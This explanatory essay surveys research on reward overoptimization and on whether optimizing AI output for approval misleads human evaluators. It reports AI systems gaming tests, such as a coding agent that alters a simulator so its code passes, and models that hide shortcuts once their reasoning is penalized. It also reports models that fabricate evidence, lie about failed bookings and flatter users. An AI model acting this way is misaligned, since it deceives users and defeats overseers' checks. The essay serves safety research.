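### Errors that grow faster than the score

Stuart Armstrong's essay *All I know is Goodhart* separates two claims that are often called Goodhart's law: that a proxy differs from the real goal, and that maximizing the proxy is bad for the real goal. His example is a factory whose owner wants nails but rewards a powerful AI for straight pieces of metal. As the AI takes over more of the world's metal, there are far more straight pieces and far fewer nails.

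A different owner might want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The same proxy would be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, but maximizing it would serve this owner very well. A gap between proxy and goal therefore doesn't by itself make optimization harmful.

In terms of plans, let $p_0$ be what people would do without the AI and $p^*$ the plan with the highest approval. Since $V = A - E$, the search leaves people worse off exactly when

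$$E(p^*) - E(p_0) \;>\; A(p^*) - A(p_0)$$

More optimization lowers true quality when the evaluators' error grows by more than the score does. Armstrong argues that an AI told to expect this could combine it with what it knows about possible goals, and would then no longer maximize the proxy blindly. A commenter objected that the AI might simply avoid the one policy it knew to be bad and find a very different policy that exploits the proxy in another way. Armstrong grants that the AI would need other information as well to find the right goal.

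Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss from maximizing a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the best achievable true value minus the true value that results from maximizing the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the starting true value minus that same result. In his example of happiness and beauty, the best achievable total is about 6.64 and maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25, so the ideal loss is 2.39 whatever the starting value. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts at 6, but −0.25, a gain, if it starts at 4.

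An ideal loss is easy to establish because it only requires that every best achievable world have more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits. An actual loss requires Neth's stronger condition, Actual Balance, which compares the result with today's world.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which strong optimization is catastrophic but some optimization is better than none. In one example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have done this, and its faulty code would probably never have been accepted.

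They prove that a proxy safe enough for a very capable agent must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes the proxy must cover to include one the agent can bring about. For realistic tasks, they expect it to be prohibitively large. They also prove that, however little information people supply, some proxy combined with a suitable limit on optimization does better than an uninformed agent.

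The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between them. Human judgments generalize more widely than that, since someone who dislikes one flooded cellar will dislike others. The theorems also concern objectives that score outcomes, whereas an evaluator who rates a plan is rating a proposed action, though partly by forecasting its outcome.

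Results of this kind often show only that a dangerous proxy is possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any error, however small, there is a catastrophic proxy that differs from people's values only in a tiny region around the worst possible state. The paper calls this proxy unnatural and says that the most natural proxies meeting a strict standard would probably be well aligned. Experiments are needed to find out how common harmful proxies are in practice.

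### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this effect in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled pairs of answers with this "gold" model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. They then used the gold model to score the results.

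The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different for each method. They depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data trained it. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

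| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | twice the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which means a later and higher peak. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

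Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, the model might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues think the reward model's errors must depend on true quality, since light-tailed errors independent of it would not produce a decline.

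The same pattern appears when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fitted this case, with GPT-4 judging quality.

A recent study asks how far better data can postpone the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true quality as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

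$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of human comparisons and $p$ the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Once $K$ passes the second term, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Optimizing beyond that point can only waste effort or do harm.

The test of this prediction used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in line with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. If the square-root law holds, squaring the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

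### A stronger judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a more accurate judge prevents the decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical and science questions. As in the Rubric Dropout experiments, the reward came from an AI judge that checked each answer against a weighted list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

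A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same lists but did not influence training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | New credits that were wrong, medical | New credits that were wrong, science |
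|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | 82.9%, 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. By the end of medical training, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress came from the judge's mistakes. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

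On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained under the weak judge scored highest at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, though it still scored above its starting point. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, the gold score without dropout peaked and then fell, as the HealthBench score did under the weak judge.

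The strong judge made about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the same general topic in place of the specific point. These proportions hardly changed during training. GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, wrote the descriptions behind this classification, so the similarity may partly reflect its way of describing errors. Even so, the stronger judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, and a harder search might still exploit them.

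Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without consulting the panel. They let the model see the checklist, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. This likelihood tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Developers could use it to decide when to stop. But it measures how well the model has learned the checklist, so it can't detect problems the checklist omits.

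### Flaws that the checklist omits

The strong judge applied the checklist well, but the answers still got worse in ways the checklist didn't cover. When the panel of three judges graded the medical answers by the checklist, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of the questions. When the same judges compared the answers without the checklist, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

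On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. By this measure, optimization left the model worse than before training, which is a more serious failure than improving less than promised.

Quality fell because of what the checklists reward. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to claims that the judge had to check for truth. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers grew longer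 and contained more false claims.

A more accurate judge cannot make up for what a checklist omits, because it can be right about every item listed and still miss the omission. If a homeowner's checklist asks for a staircase, a damp-proof membrane and a ventilation plan, a perfect inspector will pass a cellar that has all three but no drainage. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one still roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions. That loss came partly from wrongly given credit, which the strong judge reduced, and partly from the list, which it had to follow.

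The researchers ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem. Their analysis shows that inclusion criteria are correlated with longer, less accurate answers, but not that one causes the other. HealthBench is also a checklist that mostly rewards inclusion, so the strong judge's continued progress on it is weaker evidence of better answers than it seems.

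### Model judges and short answers

In all these experiments, another AI model judges true quality, and its scores can be wrong. Gao and colleagues asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, as one would expect if harder selection does harm. But the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

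Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, but not the gold judge's consistent errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and the judge that labeled its data. The results therefore don't show how far that judge's scores are from what people want. If the reward model and the gold judge miss the same flaw, the gold score can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall.

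Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as human graders agree with one another. This supports the panel's grading of individual criteria, but it is weaker evidence about how the panel grades optimized answers, or about mistakes that the experts share.

The outputs were also mostly answers, which a judge can assess from the text alone. A plan's quality becomes clear only after people carry it out, and a long plan has more details for a search to adjust. Evaluators will therefore probably make larger errors on plans than on answers, but the experiments can't be used to estimate how much optimization it would take before a plan's true value starts to fall. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

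### A penalty on written reasoning

Operators may want to read an AI's written reasoning as well as its plan, in case it reveals a shortcut. A training accident at Google shows how optimization can spoil this evidence too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model.

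Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which may become more common during training anyway. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone who judged the penalized model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving while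 it took more of them.

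## Whether optimizing for approval misleads people

An AI judge might miss a flaw that would be obvious to a person, so experiments with AI judges can't settle whether optimizing plans for approval would mislead a human operator. There is less evidence from human evaluators, and researchers dispute the most direct piece of it.

### Checking answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on scores derived from human judgments, then had people check the outputs within a time limit. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

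For the reading task, the researchers tried a "task-specific" reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a "general" one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two chatbots' replies they prefer. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they studied how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

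Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers. They had three minutes for each one and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
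|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general score | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific score, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

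One can work out from these figures where the extra approval went. Let $a$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, $b$ the share that are correct and approved, and $c$ the share that are correct. The approval rate is $a+b$, and the rate of mistaken verdicts is $a+(c-b)$. If $c$ stays the same, then

$$\Delta a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{mistakes}\right)$$

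In the programming task, approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 points, which accounts for practically all the additional approval. In the reading task with the task-specific score, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approvals of correct answers fell by about 5.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

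In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes argued for both. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and its structure was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it and instead wrote three tests, all of which it passed.

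Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the human-derived scores. On the reading task, people often answered that they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded convincing explanations. This comparison suggests that the imperfect scores, rather than training in general, caused the misleading outputs.

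### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that when they reran the reading experiment with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the information the models received. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut each one to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models received none of the story. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could raise the score mainly by making answers sound right.

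The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%.

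To separate the causes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but took the stories away again. Accuracy then rose only slightly above chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But removing the stories did not bring back what they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls. This weakens their claim that the missing information fully accounts for the original reward hacking. Their definition is also stricter than the one that matters here, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance is still learning to win its judge's approval without getting better at the task.

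The re-examination also has large gaps, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so they tested whether the model exploited its reward model, not whether it misled people. They didn't rerun the task-specific setting, which has the same fault, or retrain the programming model.

According to their account, the original authors consider the limited information part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. They argued that smaller developers still cut long inputs, and they stood by their description of the deception as unintended. Their defense works better for the reward model than for the model in training. Most people would need well over ten minutes to read one of these passages, so scoring answers without the story crudely imitates a reader who has three minutes. But a developer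 who wanted correct answers would have no reason to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper did not mention the missing stories and presented the setup as ordinary practice.

The human verdicts are still valid. They support the claim that when a training score can't measure correctness, training can make wrong outputs more convincing to people, including people whose judgments weren't used in the training. They can't be used to estimate how strong the effect is in a well-built system. The corrected run suggests that the effect may be small or absent when the model can find the right answer and its judge can recognize it. The programming result is more reliable than the reading results because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the faults removed.

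Neither team tested the case most relevant to an operator reviewing an AI's plan, in which the AI has more information than its evaluator. In the original reading experiment, neither the model nor its judge had the story, and in the corrected one, both did. If only the model had the story, it could learn to answer honestly, because correct answers are easier to defend, or it could learn which false answers the judge can't catch.

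### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot developers also collect ratings from users, and a model can learn a good deal about a user during a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used AI models to play the users and started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developers had already trained to behave safely.

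Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them it had booked the ticket. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

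The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to pick them out from background details, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A little arithmetic explains why targeting pays. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ among the susceptible 2% and lowers it by $l$ among the rest. If the model gives the reply to everyone, the average rating changes by

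$$0.02\,g - 0.98\,l$$

which is a gain only if $g$ is more than 49 times $l$. If the model gives it only to susceptible users, the average rises by $0.02\,g$, however strongly the others would have objected.

Paid evaluators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit evaluators only in ways that work on average across the whole pool. The same limit applies when evaluators are drawn in secret.

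Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking anything. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but had little effect on the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on these tests.

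The researchers used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are or how strongly they would reward it. Williams and colleagues say that repeated testing on real users would have been very costly and might have been unethical. They cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support for their results. Micah Carroll, who shared the lead on the simulated-user study, later helped to write the critique of Wen's study. He and his coauthors still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish training on users' feedback, where they say this has happened in practice, from training on paid evaluators' ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on feedback raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language.

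### An update that users liked

A milder form of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because they can favor agreeable replies.

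User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The model had been trained partly on users' immediate reactions, so those reactions were no longer an independent check on the result.

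This is evidence from real people at a very large scale, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

People also noticed the fault quickly. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, revised the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. People who looked at many conversations could evidently see a problem that individual users had rewarded. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An operator who approves a plan to drain a marsh can't correct that mistake by watching what happens over the following days, as a chatbot's developer can.

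### How well people check an AI agent's work

More recent studies with human evaluators examine AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes silently introduced a defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

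Presenting an agent's work more clearly doesn't necessarily help people judge it accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read an ordinary record of an agent's steps. The paper then introduced an interface that lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

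These experiments show that people have blind spots that optimizing for approval could exploit. They didn't test whether optimization would find these blind spots, because nobody had trained the agents or selected their work for the approval of such evaluators.

### Reviewing plans before anyone carries them out

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to an operator's situation. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plans, and others had to accept them as written.

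Three of the six plans were flawed. A plan for two currency exchanges put both in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it made the first exchange and skipped the second. A plan for paying a credit-card bill left out the step of looking up the full card number. A plan for booking a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's available actions.

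Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. Averaged over the plans, both rates were about 87%. They ranged from 79% to 97% for flawed plans, depending on the plan and the group, and from 81% to 97% for correct ones.

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it appears. Participants were asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result, and the flawed credit-card plan did so more than 70% of the time. The currency plan is the clearest failure, because 80% to 89% of these participants trusted it even though it never worked as written. Its flaw partly involved the assistant's formatting rules, which a tutorial had explained to participants shortly before.

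Letting people edit the plans removed some errors and introduced others. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But it also damaged the three correct plans, whose average quality fell from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did not make people's trust more accurate, and participants who edited plans reported more mental effort and less confidence.

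A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result. He and colleagues rated the plan for a trip to Japan as correct, but the assistant usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out, and only 6% of unsupervised attempts produced the right one. The figure rose to 23% when people who hadn't edited the plan could intervene during execution. Approving a plan can also create false confidence in its execution. In interviews described in *Waypoint* (2026), software developers sometimes assumed that an agent had followed its plan and reviewed its code less carefully as a result. *Waypoint* also describes an earlier system, HULA, which requires engineers to approve a coding plan before the AI writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of its plans, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many of those plans were good enough to approve.

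Trust followed quality much better in a smaller experiment. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. All the plans from a conventional planning program were correct, while half of those from GPT-4o were wrong. Before learning whether each plan was correct, participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at an average of 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o. They judged 88% of the conventional planner's plans correctly and 76% of GPT-4o's, a difference that could be due to chance.

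The robot puzzle is probably easier to judge because its description includes everything relevant, so a patient reader can follow each ball from room to room. To find the flaw in the currency plan, a reader has to know how the assistant will interpret a step. Most real plans are like the currency plan in that their success depends on facts the description leaves out.

Chen and colleagues also gave people explanations, which raised the share of correct judgments to 88%. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI's own explanations would help, and an AI seeking approval might write very different ones.

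In another version, participants chose a line in the plan and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Average trust was higher with the rewrite than without it (4.5 vs. 3.9), but the share of correct judgments was lower (69% vs. 76%). Either difference could be due to chance. If they are real, asking for revisions may reassure an operator without improving the plan.

### Testing plans selected for approval

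Nobody had optimized the plans in these studies for the participants' approval. The currency plan fooled people by accident, so the experiments measure how people respond to an ordinary flaw. To measure the effect of optimization, researchers would have to vary how strongly they select plans for approval and then have people judge the selected plans.

For example, researchers could have an AI write 1,000 plans for each of many tasks. A model trained on earlier human ratings would choose the plan with the highest predicted approval from sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plans. New evaluators, who don't know how each plan was chosen, would accept or reject it within a realistic time limit. The researchers would then carry out every plan the evaluators judged, including the rejected ones, in a simulation or on tasks with quick results.

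Researchers would need to measure both how often people accept flawed plans and how good the accepted plans are. Selection could make flawed plans rarer but the remaining ones more convincing. People would then be easier to mislead but might still be better off. Choosing some plans by their actual results would provide a comparison like the one Wen and colleagues made. Giving only some evaluators the facts that the planner had would test whether better information removes the effect.

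A test would need tasks where people catch most ordinary flaws. In the everyday tasks, participants already trusted about 87% of the flawed plans, so optimization could have raised this by at most 13 percentage points. The test would also need many more judgments to detect a small effect than a large one. If people accept 41% of flawed plans without selection, about 65 independent judgments of flawed plans in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase to 65%, the size of the effect in the disputed reading experiment. Detecting an increase to 46% would take about 1,500 in each group.
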